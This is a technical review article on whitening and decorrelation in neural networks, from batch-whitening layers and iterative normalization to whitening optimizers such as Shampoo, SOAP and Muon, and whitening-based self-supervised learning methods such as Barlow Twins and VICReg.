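One experiment compared PCA and ZCA whitening on handwritten digits, using perceptrons with 100 units per hidden layer. A four-layer network stayed close to random guessing with PCA whitening, but with ZCA whitening it trained better than a network without whitening. Each step used the full training set, so any swaps of the whitened axes between steps must have come from changes in the weights, not from differences between batches.

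Later measurements support the explanation that axis swapping made PCA whitening fail, which the failure alone doesn't prove. In *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measured how much one example's whitened activations vary when the rest of the batch changes. For PCA whitening, this variation was about equally large at all batch sizes from 128 to 4,096. If inaccurate covariance estimates had caused it, larger batches should have reduced it.

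They also tried PCA whitening in one layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 59.9% when the layer stored an average of the whitening matrices, but only to 70.0% when it stored an average covariance matrix and derived the whitening matrix from it after training. So training with PCA whitening worked reasonably well in this network, and most of the loss in accuracy came from averaging matrices whose rows kept changing order.

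### Whitening in groups

A batch gives only a rough estimate of a large covariance matrix. If 128 units were truly uncorrelated and each had variance 1, the eigenvalues estimated from 256 examples would range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Full whitening would stretch the direction with the smallest estimated variance by a factor of 3.4, even though it needed no correction. With 16 units, the estimates would range from about 0.56 to 1.56, and the largest stretch would be a factor of 1.3.

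Huang and colleagues therefore split the units of a layer into groups and whitened each group separately, which leaves any correlations between groups in place. They tested several group sizes on a six-layer perceptron with 128 units per hidden layer, trained on 11,554 face photographs in batches of 256. Groups of 16 reduced the training loss faster than either full whitening or groups of one, which amount to standardization. This comparison doesn't show which group size gives the best accuracy on new faces.

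### What one whitening layer gained and cost

Whitening should speed up training by lowering the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When the loss has a high condition number, the learning rate must be small enough for the steepest direction, so progress along the flattest directions is slow. In the two-unit layer from the first section, whitening reduces the condition number from 9 to 1.

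In another experiment on faces, Huang and colleagues computed the condition number of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a network's predictions are to changes in its weights. For the last layer of a five-layer perceptron, the condition number was lower with whitening than with batch normalization or three other alternatives. Training with whitening also took less total time, although each step took twice as long as with batch normalization.

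The tests on residual networks (image classifiers in which blocks of layers add their output to their input) replaced only one batch normalization layer with a whitening layer, the one before the first block. On CIFAR-10, the test error of ResNet-56, which has 56 layers, fell from 7.21% to 6.49%, averaged over five runs. The baseline may have been slightly weak, since the original ResNet paper reported 6.97% from a single run. The gain was smaller in shallower networks, and only 0.17 points in the 20-layer one. On ImageNet, the error of ResNet-50 fell from 24.87% to 24.29%, but that of ResNet-34 fell only from 26.53% to 26.46%.

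The slowdown from whitening depended heavily on the hardware. For ResNet-50, a training step took 0.80 seconds instead of 0.69 on a single graphics processor, an increase of 16%, and 1.12 seconds instead of 0.51 on several. For VGG-A, another image classifier, a pass through the data took almost three times as long with groups of 16 and six times as long with groups of 512. Huang and colleagues attribute much of this to unoptimized code that whitened the groups one after another.

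### Partial whitening by iteration

Lei Huang, who led the 2018 work, also led its two main successors. The first of them, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, avoided eigenvectors altogether. It divides the covariance matrix by the total variance to get Σ_N, whose eigenvalues sum to 1, and then approximates the inverse square root by repeating

$$P_0=I,\qquad P_k=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(3P_{k-1}-P_{k-1}^{3}\Sigma_N\right)$$

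The iterative method needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. For a layer with 64 channels, five iterations took 7.4 milliseconds, including computing the gradient, compared with 15.9 milliseconds for the 2018 method.

Stopping after a few iterations also gives useful partial whitening. In the two-unit layer, the eigenvalues of Σ_N are 0.9 and 0.1. The output variances are 0.99 and 0.21 after one iteration, 1.00 and 0.69 after three, and 1.00 and 0.99 after five. But each iteration can multiply the standard deviation along a direction by at most 1.5, which limits the increase over five iterations to a factor of about 7.6. A direction with a thousandth of the total variance therefore ends up with a variance of about 0.06 instead of 1. Much like the regularized ZCA described in the previous section, the method equalizes the variances of strong directions but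 leaves weak directions with low variance.

Huang and colleagues tried up to seven iterations on CIFAR-10 and settled on five. Seven slowed training and clearly raised the test error. They also trained a perceptron on handwritten digits with all 60,000 training images in one batch, where sampling error should hardly matter. Even then, full whitening trained more slowly than five iterations and did worse on test images. This suggests that boosting weak directions does harm beyond that caused by poor estimates.

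In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one such whitening layer reduced the error from 29.76% to 29.34%. Replacing every batch normalization layer reduced it only to 29.30%. Adding a second whitening layer just before the final linear classifier worked better, reducing the error to 28.86%. The table compares results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, including those of the 2020 paper, which used Iterative Normalization but stored the covariance matrix.

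| Method | Layers whitened | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decorrelated Batch Normalization (2018) | One | 24.87% | 24.29% |
| Iterative Normalization (2019) | One | 23.95% | 23.28% |
| Iterative Normalization (2019) | Two | 23.95% | 22.91% |
| Iterative Normalization, covariance stored (2020) | Two | 23.80% | 22.82% |
| Iterative Normalization, covariance stored (2020) | About a third of all | 23.80% | 22.72% |

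The gains are consistent but small compared with the effect of other choices. The error of the *unwhitened* network fell by 0.92 points between the first two papers, more than the improvement from the 2018 layer. The later paper trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 90 and reduced the learning rate one additional time.

### Randomness between batches

Whitening adds randomness to training because an example's activations depend on the other examples in its batch. Huang and colleagues argued in 2020 that this randomness explains much of the difference between whitening methods, all of which improve the condition number equally. On artificial data, batch normalization produced the least randomness, followed by ZCA, Cholesky and PCA whitening. The three whitening methods kept this order in a four-layer perceptron with 256 units per layer. Batch normalization trained better than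 full ZCA whitening, but ZCA in groups of 16 trained better than batch normalization. These results are correlations, and using smaller groups also changes the amount of whitening, so they don't show that randomness is the cause.

The same paper explains why storing the covariance is better than storing the whitening matrix. Suppose a direction has an estimated variance of 0.5 in one batch and 1.5 in the next. The average variance is 1, which gives a scaling factor of 1. But the scaling factors for the two batches are 1.41 and 0.82, which average 1.12. A network that stores this average stretches the direction too much on new inputs, and the error grows as the variance estimates become noisier.

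With these improvements, whitening two layers of ResNet-50 added 7% to the training time, and whitening about a third of the layers added 30%. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) points out that fewer iterations and smaller groups reduce the randomness but also whiten less, and that tuning them for the best balance is hard.

### Learning the decorrelation matrix

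Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation*, stopped computing a new whitening matrix for every batch. Each layer has a matrix *R* that starts as the identity and changes slowly during training. The layer multiplies its input *x* by *R* to get *z* = *Rx* and then applies its ordinary weights to *z*. After each batch, *R* changes according to

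$$R\leftarrow R-\epsilon\,\big\langle(1-\kappa)\,C+\kappa V\big\rangle R$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the batch. *C* is the matrix *zz*ᵀ with its diagonal set to zero, so it contains only the products of different coordinates. *V* is a diagonal matrix with entries *z*ᵢ² − 1. The first term therefore pushes covariances towards zero and the second pushes variances towards 1. The setting κ determines the balance between them, and κ = 0 gives decorrelation without whitening.

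In the earlier two-unit layer, with κ = 0 and a large step size of ε = 0.1, *C* averages 0.8 off the diagonal, so after one step *R* has ones on the diagonal and −0.08 elsewhere. This reduces the covariance between the units from 0.8 to 0.65. Many smaller steps would bring it to zero but leave each unit with a variance of about 0.6. The second term would correct that variance.

The update needs no eigenvectors, and Dalm and colleagues found that a tenth of each batch was enough to compute it. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 with κ = 0.5 reached a test accuracy of 55.2%, against 54.1% for ordinary training. It matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 hours instead of 3.7, which is 59% less time, even though each pass through the data took 13% longer.

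Dalm and colleagues measured this saving in an unusual setup, without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping and flipping images. Both accuracies are far below the 70% that ResNet-18 reached in the 2020 experiments. Ordinary training peaked after 12 of its 50 passes and then overfitted. The time savings also shrank as networks got larger.

*Decorrelation Speeds Up Vision Transformers* (Carrigg, van Gastel and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller reduction in training time in a more modern network. The researchers used the rule with κ = 0 to train a transformer to fill in hidden parts of images, on a tenth of ImageNet. Each pass took 37.3% longer, but the network matched the best loss of ordinary training in 21.1% less time. They decorrelated only the encoder, the part that turns the visible patches into activations, because decorrelating the decoder made training unstable.

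### Why language models do without these layers

Standard language models use layer normalization or a simpler variant, both of which rescale each token's activation vector using only that vector. Whitening requires a covariance matrix, which is estimated from many tokens. If a layer estimated it from the batch, the activations at one token would depend on other texts and on later tokens in the same text, which the model is supposed to predict. Large models also train on many processors, and each whitening layer would have to combine covariance estimates from all of them before the next layer could start.

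A learned matrix *R* mostly avoids these problems, but every input it decorrelates needs its own matrix. With 4,096 units, each matrix adds nearly 17 million numbers. The instability that Carrigg and colleagues ran into suggests that *R* also isn't simple to add to a transformer.

*Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* (Ahmad, 2024) describes two remedies for correlated inputs. One is to decorrelate the inputs of each layer, and the other is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' correlation matrix. If *R* whitens a layer's inputs and stays fixed, both remedies lead to the same update, for the same reason that Newton's method on raw data matches gradient descent on whitened data in a linear model. An optimizer can therefore provide a similar benefit without changing the network or delaying the calculation of activations, which is probably the main reason whitening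 in language models has moved to the optimizer.

*What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025) reports that much of the benefit of one such optimizer, SOAP, came from a single type of weight matrix in the transformer's feed-forward blocks. The paper suggests that the 3,072 activations entering this matrix are highly correlated.

### Whether the features differ

Most of these experiments measured loss, accuracy and time. A network that trains faster may learn the same features sooner. In decorrelated backpropagation, *W* and *R* merge into one ordinary matrix after training, so the finished network could in principle have come from ordinary training.

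Dalm and colleagues found slightly lower test loss at the same training loss, which indicates that the networks had learned somewhat different functions. Carrigg and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders to label every pixel of an image, and the encoder trained with decorrelation scored 1.1 points higher on a standard measure of overlap. But that encoder had also reached a lower loss before fine-tuning, so it may just have been better trained.

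Decorrelation during training also does not guarantee that a probe will read uncorrelated activations. The rule decorrelates *Rx*, an intermediate result that disappears when the matrices merge, while the layer's input *x* can stay correlated. In batch whitening, the learned scales and the nonlinearity that follow can reintroduce correlations. To know whether a probe's inputs are correlated, a researcher has to measure them where the probe reads them.

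*The Impact of Decorrelation on Transformer Interpretation Methods* (2025) examined how decorrelation affects interpretation of the language model BERT. Decorrelating the embeddings made weights in the middle attention layers sparser and considerably improved the quality of interpretations. Decorrelating the attention maps (tables of how much each token draws on the others) helped less and sometimes made the model perform worse.

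### Aligning axes with concepts

The most direct evidence about features comes from Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, and Chen and colleagues used this freedom to give individual axes a meaning. They chose concepts such as "airplane" and "bed", collected example images of each, and learned a rotation that gives the images of each concept high values on an axis of its own. In its simplest form, the rotation *Q* solves

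$$\max_{Q^{T}Q=I}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}q_j\cdot\bar{z}_j$$

where *q*ⱼ is the axis for concept *j* and *z̄*ⱼ is the average whitened activation vector of its example images. With only one concept, the best axis points along *z̄*. This is equivalent to taking the difference between the concept's average activation and the overall average and correcting it for covariance, as in linear discriminant analysis. With several concepts, the axes also have to stay at right angles to one another.

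Chen and colleagues took networks trained to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, replaced one batch normalization layer in each with a whitening layer, and trained them for one more pass through the data. Every 20 batches, they used the concept images to update the rotation. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four networks. In ResNet-50, for example, it rose from 54.7% to 54.9%.

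They then measured how well a layer near the end of ResNet-18 separated seven concepts. Images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 with batch normalization and 0.05 with Concept Whitening. The ratio of this similarity to the similarity between images of the same concept fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Training the layer to classify the concepts, without whitening, only reduced the ratio to 0.85. Since rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors, the improvement must come mainly from whitening and not from aligning the axes. Some of the improvement is automatic, because centering and whitening any dataset brings the average cosine similarity between its vectors close to zero.

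A second test measured how well a single axis identifies its concept, using AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept scores higher than a random image of something else. For most of the 14 concepts tested, the whitened axes scored higher than the best single unit of an ordinary network and higher than directions from two methods that fit linear classifiers to its activations. The comparison with the linear classifiers is not entirely fair, because Chen and colleagues trained them to distinguish cropped pictures of an object from random scenes but tested them on distinguishing it from cropped pictures of other objects. None of the three alternatives used whitening, so the test also doesn't measure how much of the advantage a probe would gain from whitening the activations of an unchanged network.

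The axes revealed what different layers represent. In the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or gray objects on a blue background, and those on the "bed" axis had warm colors. An axis named for a concept can thus track something much simpler than the concept. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in early layers, and the order reversed in later ones. In the sixteenth layer, the top images showed the objects the axes were named for.

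Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because real concepts are often correlated. Most photographs of flying airplanes include sky. If the axes for "airplane" and "sky" must be uncorrelated across the dataset, at least one of them can't just record whether its concept is present. The researchers suggest whitening between broad topics and allowing correlations within each topic.

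## Optimizers that whiten the update

Standard language models don't use whitening layers, but some of the largest are now trained with an optimizer that whitens the weight updates. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are the best-known optimizers of this kind. They change only the matrix that training adds to a layer's weights at each step and leave the forward pass alone, so the layer's activations can remain strongly correlated.

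### Correlated inputs and lopsided gradients

The gradient of a layer's weights depends directly on the layer's inputs, as in the section on whitening data. With *x* for an example's input activations and δ for the error signal at the layer's outputs, the gradient for a batch is the sum

$$G=\sum_i \delta_i x_i^{T}$$

Each row of *G* is therefore a weighted sum of the input vectors. If the inputs vary mostly along one direction, the gradient usually points mostly along that direction too.

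For a linear layer with squared error, the average gradient is proportional to *E*Σ, where *E* is the difference between the current weights and the best ones. If the two-unit layer's weights are equally wrong along (1, 1) and (1, −1), a plain gradient step corrects nine times as much of the error along (1, 1) as along (1, −1).

Singular values describe this imbalance for any matrix. We can write a gradient as a sum of terms *s·uv*ᵀ, where the input directions *v* are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions *u*, and each *s* is a singular value. Adding such a term to the weights changes the layer's response to inputs along *v* by an amount proportional to *s*. In the vision transformers trained for *Muon in Vision Transformers* (Southworth, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the singular values of the gradients spanned two to four orders of magnitude.

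Multiplying the gradient by Σ⁻¹ would remove only the imbalance that comes from the inputs. In the linear example, it turns *E*Σ back into *E*, so directions with more remaining error still get larger updates. Muon also removes that difference, making the update about equally large in every direction the gradient contains.

### One gradient under four optimizers

Take the gradient

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5.05 & 4.95\\ 4.95 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

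Suppose a layer's gradient matrix turns (1, 1) into (10, 10) and (1, −1) into (0.1, −0.1), so its singular values are 10 and 0.1. A plain gradient step then changes the layer's response to (1, 1) a hundred times as much as its response to (1, −1).

Adam divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. This puts the entries on the same scale but doesn't equalize the strengths of the directions. If the gradient stays about the same from step to step, every entry becomes roughly 1. A 2×2 matrix of ones has singular values of 2 and 0, so the weak direction disappears.

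Shampoo keeps running averages *L* of *GG*ᵀ and *R* of *G*ᵀ*G* and uses the update

$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

If the averages contain only this one gradient, *L* and *R* both have eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, and raising these to the power −1/4 gives 0.316 and 3.16. Shampoo multiplies each singular value by its factor twice, once for *L* and once for *R*. This gives 10 × 0.316² = 1 and 0.1 × 3.16² = 1, and the update is the identity matrix.

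The matrix *R* connects Shampoo to activation whitening. For a single example, *G*ᵀ*G* equals |δ|²*xx*ᵀ. If *R* were averaged over single examples, it would be the uncentered covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, weighted toward examples with large errors. With larger batches, *G*ᵀ*G* also includes products of different examples' inputs.

SOAP uses the eigenvectors of *L* and *R* as axes, runs Adam along those axes, and rotates the result back. Muon needs neither *L* nor *R*. It works directly on the momentum matrix, a running sum of recent gradients, and approximates the matrix that has the same singular directions and singular values of 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeta*, write out the usual procedure, which divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeats

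$$X\leftarrow 3.4445\,X-4.7750\,(XX^{T})X+2.0315\,(XX^{T})^{2}X$$

five times. In the example, the singular values start at 1.00 and 0.01. They are 0.72 and 0.40 after three repetitions and 0.70 and 0.70 after five. The common factor of 0.70 doesn't matter much, because the learning rate sets the overall size of the step.

Like Iterative Normalization, this procedure uses only matrix multiplications and whitens the weakest directions only partly. Each repetition can multiply a singular value by at most 3.44, so five repetitions can multiply it by at most about 485. A direction that starts at a ten-thousandth of the matrix's overall size therefore ends up at about 0.05.

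### How many steps whitening saves

Computing the inverse roots of *L* and *R* is slow, so Shampoo usually reuses them for several steps. Frans, Levine and Abbeel (2025), in *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training*, found that this made training unstable. Across a range of learning rates and reuse periods, Shampoo diverged in more than half of their runs, including every run that reused the matrices for more than 25 steps. The example suggests that this happens because the stored matrices no longer fit the current gradient. They multiply the weak direction by 10 in total, so if a later gradient has a singular value of 5 in that direction, the update there is 50 instead of 1.

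The SPlus optimizer keeps Shampoo's axes but uses only the sign of each entry along them, which limits the size of the update and lets SPlus reuse the same axes for 100 steps. The tests used transformers with 160 million parameters that modeled text, classified images or generated images. For each task, the runs started from three points in training and continued for 10,000 steps. On average, SPlus matched Adam's validation loss in 44% of the steps and 62% of the wall-clock time that Adam needed.

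SPlus's speedup can't be attributed to whitening alone, because SPlus also evaluates the network with a running average of its recent weights. In the same tests, Schedule-Free Adam, which averages weights but doesn't whiten matrices, needed 68% of Adam's steps and 65% of its time, saving nearly the same amount of time as SPlus.

A later comparison by the same three researchers, *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, left out weight averaging and tuned four settings separately for each optimizer. It also compared the final losses of complete runs, since an optimizer that leads early in training can fall behind by the end. The table shows both papers' results for language models of about the same size, trained on the same dataset.

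| Optimizer | Steps relative to Adam, SPlus paper | Steps relative to Adam, later comparison | Time per step relative to Adam, later comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shampoo | 70% | 80–83% | 3.2 |
| SOAP | 68% | 71–74% | 1.2 |
| SPlus | 42% | 80–83% | 1.3 |
| Muon | More than 100% | 80–83% | 1.07 |

SPlus lost most of its advantage, and Muon went from worse than Adam to better. In the later comparison, SOAP and Muon each reduced training time by about 11–15% after accounting for their slower steps, while SPlus didn't reduce it, though these times depend on the hardware.

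Equal singular values don't fully explain why SOAP and Muon reach a lower loss than Adam. The largest singular value of an update was about 12 times the average with Adam, two to three times with SOAP, and close to the average with Muon. Yet SOAP reached a lower loss than Muon, 2.946 against 2.964. The paper attributes the difference to SOAP also shrinking steps where gradients vary a lot from batch to batch. Adding a similar adjustment to Muon lowered its loss to 2.950, an improvement almost as large as Muon's over Adam, which reached 2.982.

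Two further experiments support the idea that correlated inputs are part of the problem. In the first, SOAP used only the input-side matrix *R* and kept most of its advantage over Adam. In the second, the researchers applied SOAP to one type of weight matrix at a time and Adam to the rest. The largest gain came from the feed-forward matrix mentioned in the previous section. The model computes this matrix's 3,072 inputs by multiplying 768 numbers by another matrix and then applying a nonlinearity. Before the nonlinearity, the 3,072 values can vary in at most 768 directions, so many of them must be correlated. The researchers didn't measure whether the correlations remain afterward, and they present this explanation for the gain as a hypothesis.

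The SPlus paper leaves tests with billions of parameters to future work. Muon has been used in much larger training runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared it with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and they mention its use in a Kimi model with 1.1 trillion. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, list DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Such runs show that Muon works at that scale, but we can't tell how many steps it saves without a matching Adam run.

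### Learning features one by one or all at once

Gradient descent on a one-layer linear model learns high-variance directions first, and whitening the inputs removes that order. In a network with two linear layers, an order remains even when the inputs are white. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so a direction grows slowly while the weights along it are small. If *s* measures how strongly a direction of the input predicts the output, the network's weight θ along it follows

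$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta\,(s-\theta)$$

up to a choice of time unit. Suppose two directions have strengths of 4 and 1 and both weights start at 0.0001. The network has learned half of the strong one at *t* = 2.6, when it has learned almost nothing of the weak one. It reaches the halfway point for the weak one only at *t* = 9.2.

Dragutinović and colleagues compare this with a simplified Muon that has no momentum and makes all singular values of the update exactly equal. Both weights then grow as *t*² until they reach their final values. At *t* = 1 the network has fully learned the weak direction and a quarter of the strong one, and it finishes learning the strong one at *t* = 2. Muon thus removes the tendency to learn the strong direction first, which remains when the inputs are whitened.

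To test whether this matters in a nonlinear network, they added one bright pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could use either the shape or the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network in batches of 64 with SGD or Muon, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit.

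With SGD, the network relied almost entirely on shape until its accuracy on plain digits peaked. With Muon, that accuracy peaked lower, and the network was already using the pixel by then. At the end of training, when the two clues disagreed, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. A brighter pixel became the stronger feature, so SGD favored it and Muon did better on plain digits. Which optimizer is safer when the training data contain a spurious feature therefore depends on whether that feature is stronger or weaker than the one we want the network to use.

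Dragutinović and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer. The probes recovered both features perfectly under both optimizers, so probe accuracy did not show which feature the network's answers mostly depended on.

Learning everything at once can also make it harder to find a shared rule. In another task, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and the correct mapping was the same for every combination. The network trained on 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD it also got the other 35 right, but with the simplified Muon it memorized the combinations it had seen. Every training combination contributes gradient to a shared solution, so plain gradient descent learns that solution fastest. Equalizing the singular values removes this advantage.

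The researchers found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, but the one trained with Muon couldn't. SGD lost this advantage when they added layer normalization or feed-forward blocks, or used cross-entropy loss, all of which are standard in language models. Every experiment in the paper ran in minutes on a single graphics processor, so the results provide little evidence about large models.

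Weak directions can also be useful to a network. Southworth and colleagues trained vision transformers on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which many species are rare. They tried four combinations of data augmentation and label smoothing, measuring accuracy for each species and then averaging. The best average was 37.7% with Muon and 28.9% with AdamW. In the attention layers, gradients were spread over up to 64 times as many singular directions under Muon as under AdamW. The researchers acknowledge that better tuning might improve AdamW's results.

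### Small batches can restore the order

The theory of parallel learning assumes that every step uses all the training data. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) tested Muon with and without this condition. They trained a two-layer linear network for 50,000 steps on 2,000 whitened examples to reproduce a 10 × 10 matrix with five nonzero singular values. Gradient descent learned the five directions one after another, from strong to weak, while Muon on the full dataset learned them in parallel. When Muon used a single example per step, it also learned them from strong to weak. The result was the same with momentum and at several learning rates.

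Noise has this effect because Muon keeps the sign of the gradient in each direction but discards its size. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Without noise, Muon takes a step of size 1 in both. If each batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is nearly random, and most of the steps cancel out. The average step is 0.080 in the first direction and 0.008 in the second, which is the same 10 to 1 ratio as in the true gradient.

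This calculation explains only part of the experiment. In Jacobs and Burkholz's two-layer equations, strong directions finish earlier, but all directions start growing at the same time. A clear sequence appeared only when they simulated the equations for 20 layers. They suggest that real batch noise has a structure that their model leaves out.

Ordinary batches may also be too large to restore the order. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, Muon still behaved differently from SGD with batches of 64 images and with batches of 512 counting sequences. Whether the order returns depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient, and that ratio is highest with a batch of one.

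For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured the effective rank of the trained weights, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses substantially. A matrix with singular values of 10 and 0.1 has an effective rank of 1.06, and one with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix that determines which image patches attend to each other rose by about 42% as the batch size increased from 256 to 6,144. They trained only one network per setting for the two largest batch sizes.

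The effect was much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 sequences raised the total effective rank from 42,928 to 43,182, or 0.6%. When the learning rate increased along with the batch size, the rise was only 0.3%, and next-token accuracy stayed at 40.8%. Effective rank describes only the finished weights, so these measurements don't establish the order in which either model learned its features.

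## Decorrelation in self-supervised learning

Whitening layers and optimizers mostly change how fast a network learns and in what order. In self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, decorrelation can determine whether it learns anything useful. One common approach randomly crops each image and shifts its colors to make two versions, called views. The network then trains to give both views the same output, in the hope that it will respond to what they share, such as the animal in the picture.

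But a network can also meet this objective by giving every image the same output. The loss is then zero and the output contains no information, a failure known as collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent collapse by pushing the outputs of different images apart, which works best with very large batches. Decorrelating the outputs also prevents collapse, without comparing different images.

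### Two kinds of collapse

Standardizing each output over the batch prevents complete collapse, but the outputs can still be correlated, or even copies of one another. A network with 64 outputs could therefore use only a few dimensions. *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) defines this milder failure, dimensional collapse, as one or more eigenvalues of the covariance matrix falling to zero. For example, the covariance matrix of two identical standardized outputs has eigenvalues of 2 and 0.

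In *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020) tried standardization alone on CIFAR-10. The loss reached zero after 50 passes through the data, but a linear classifier on the network's features was only 68.2% accurate, compared with 91.6% when they used whitening.

In *An Investigation into Whitening Loss for Self-supervised Learning*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2022) tracked the rank of the features, the number of dimensions they span. Standardization prevented collapse to a point but left the rank low, while ZCA and Cholesky whitening kept it high. PCA whitening barely reduced the loss and didn't prevent dimensional collapse. Its output for the same images kept changing during training, so the network had no stable target to match. PCA whitening had shown much the same instability in the whitening layers of supervised networks.

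### The whitening loss step by step

The method of Ermolov and colleagues works as follows:

1. Make two or four views of each image in the batch.
2. Run each view through an encoder, such as ResNet-18, to get 512 features. A small extra network, the projection head, turns these into an embedding of 64 numbers.
3. Whiten the embeddings using their mean and covariance over the batch.
4. Rescale each whitened vector *z* to a length of 1.
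5. For each pair of views of the same image, compute the squared distance between their vectors, and minimize the average over all pairs.

The squared distance between two views *i* and *j* is

$$\left\|\frac{z_i}{\|z_i\|}-\frac{z_j}{\|z_j\|}\right\|^2=2-2\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. After training, researchers discard the projection head and fit probes to the encoder's features.

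Whitening spreads the embeddings out again if the network moves them all toward one point. It also magnifies random differences between views in any direction that contains nothing else, which moves the views of an image apart. The network can therefore reach a low loss only if every direction encodes something that both views share.

Because the covariance varies from batch to batch, Ermolov and colleagues split each batch into smaller groups and whitened each group separately. Each group had twice as many vectors as the embedding had dimensions and never contained two views of the same image. In one test, the whitening itself added only 4% to the time per training step. Whitening didn't help a contrastive loss, which already prevents collapse. Adding it without step 4 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.5% to 77.4%, and adding it with step 4 made training diverge.

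Although the loss uses whitened vectors, the embeddings can remain correlated. If the two-unit layer with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 were the embedding, whitening would equalize the variances before the loss was computed, so the loss would not push the network to equalize them. Weng and colleagues prove that the method only requires the embeddings to have no zero eigenvalues.

They also fitted classifiers to the whitened output and got significantly worse results than with the encoder's features, which were far from white. They argue that this happens because whitening makes all images dissimilar, even those of the same class. This resembles the damage from whitening raw inputs, but here it affects only an output that researchers discard.

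### Penalties instead of a constraint

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, replaced the whitening step with a penalty on correlation. The method, whose name refers to Barlow's redundancy theory, computes a matrix *C* whose entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a batch, between output *i* for one view and output *j* for the other. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

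The first term makes each output agree across views, and the second makes different outputs uncorrelated. Zbontar and colleagues set λ, the weight on the second term, to 0.005, but the term can still be large because with 8,192 outputs it sums over 67 million entries. If all the outputs were copies of one perfectly stable feature, the first term would be zero and the weighted second term about 335,000. If all the outputs were uncorrelated, and each was also uncorrelated with itself across views, the total loss would be only 8,192.

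Both the agreement term and the decorrelation term are necessary. When the encoder was trained with both for 300 passes through ImageNet, a linear classifier on its features was 71.4% accurate. Removing the decorrelation term lowered accuracy to 57.3%, and removing the agreement term lowered it to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses separate penalties for the distance between the two views' embeddings, any output whose standard deviation falls below 1, and the covariances between outputs. The variance penalty prevents complete collapse, and the covariance penalty prevents dimensional collapse. VICReg and Barlow Twins both reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet after 1,000 passes, and the whitening loss reached 72.6% after 400.

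Unlike the whitening loss, these penalties push the embeddings themselves toward being white. But they too apply after the projection head, so the features given to a probe can still be correlated.

### A whitening layer at the end of the encoder

Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024), in *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*, whitened the encoder's features by adding a ZCA layer at the end of the encoder, before the projection head. They kept this layer in place when they fitted the probes. They tested six self-supervised methods with two encoders, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXtV2-Pico, on three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet).

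They measured accuracy with a linear probe and with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images. Linear accuracy rose in 30 of 36 combinations, and nearest-neighbor accuracy in 25. The median gains were 0.8 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively. The table shows the average change across the six combinations of encoder and dataset, with the range in parentheses.

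| Method | Change in linear accuracy (points) | Change in nearest-neighbor accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BYOL | +1.7 (1.1 to 2.8) | +3.5 (2.7 to 5.3) |
| SwAV, without one collapsed run | +1.4 (0.5 to 2.5) | +0.1 (−0.4 to 1.0) |
| SimCLR | +0.9 (0.0 to 2.8) | +0.9 (−0.1 to 1.5) |
| Barlow Twins | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | +0.3 (−0.3 to 1.2) |
| VICReg | 0.0 (−3.0 to 1.2) | +0.4 (−1.8 to 1.4) |
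| DINO | −0.1 (−3.6 to 3.0) | +0.4 (−2.4 to 3.8) |

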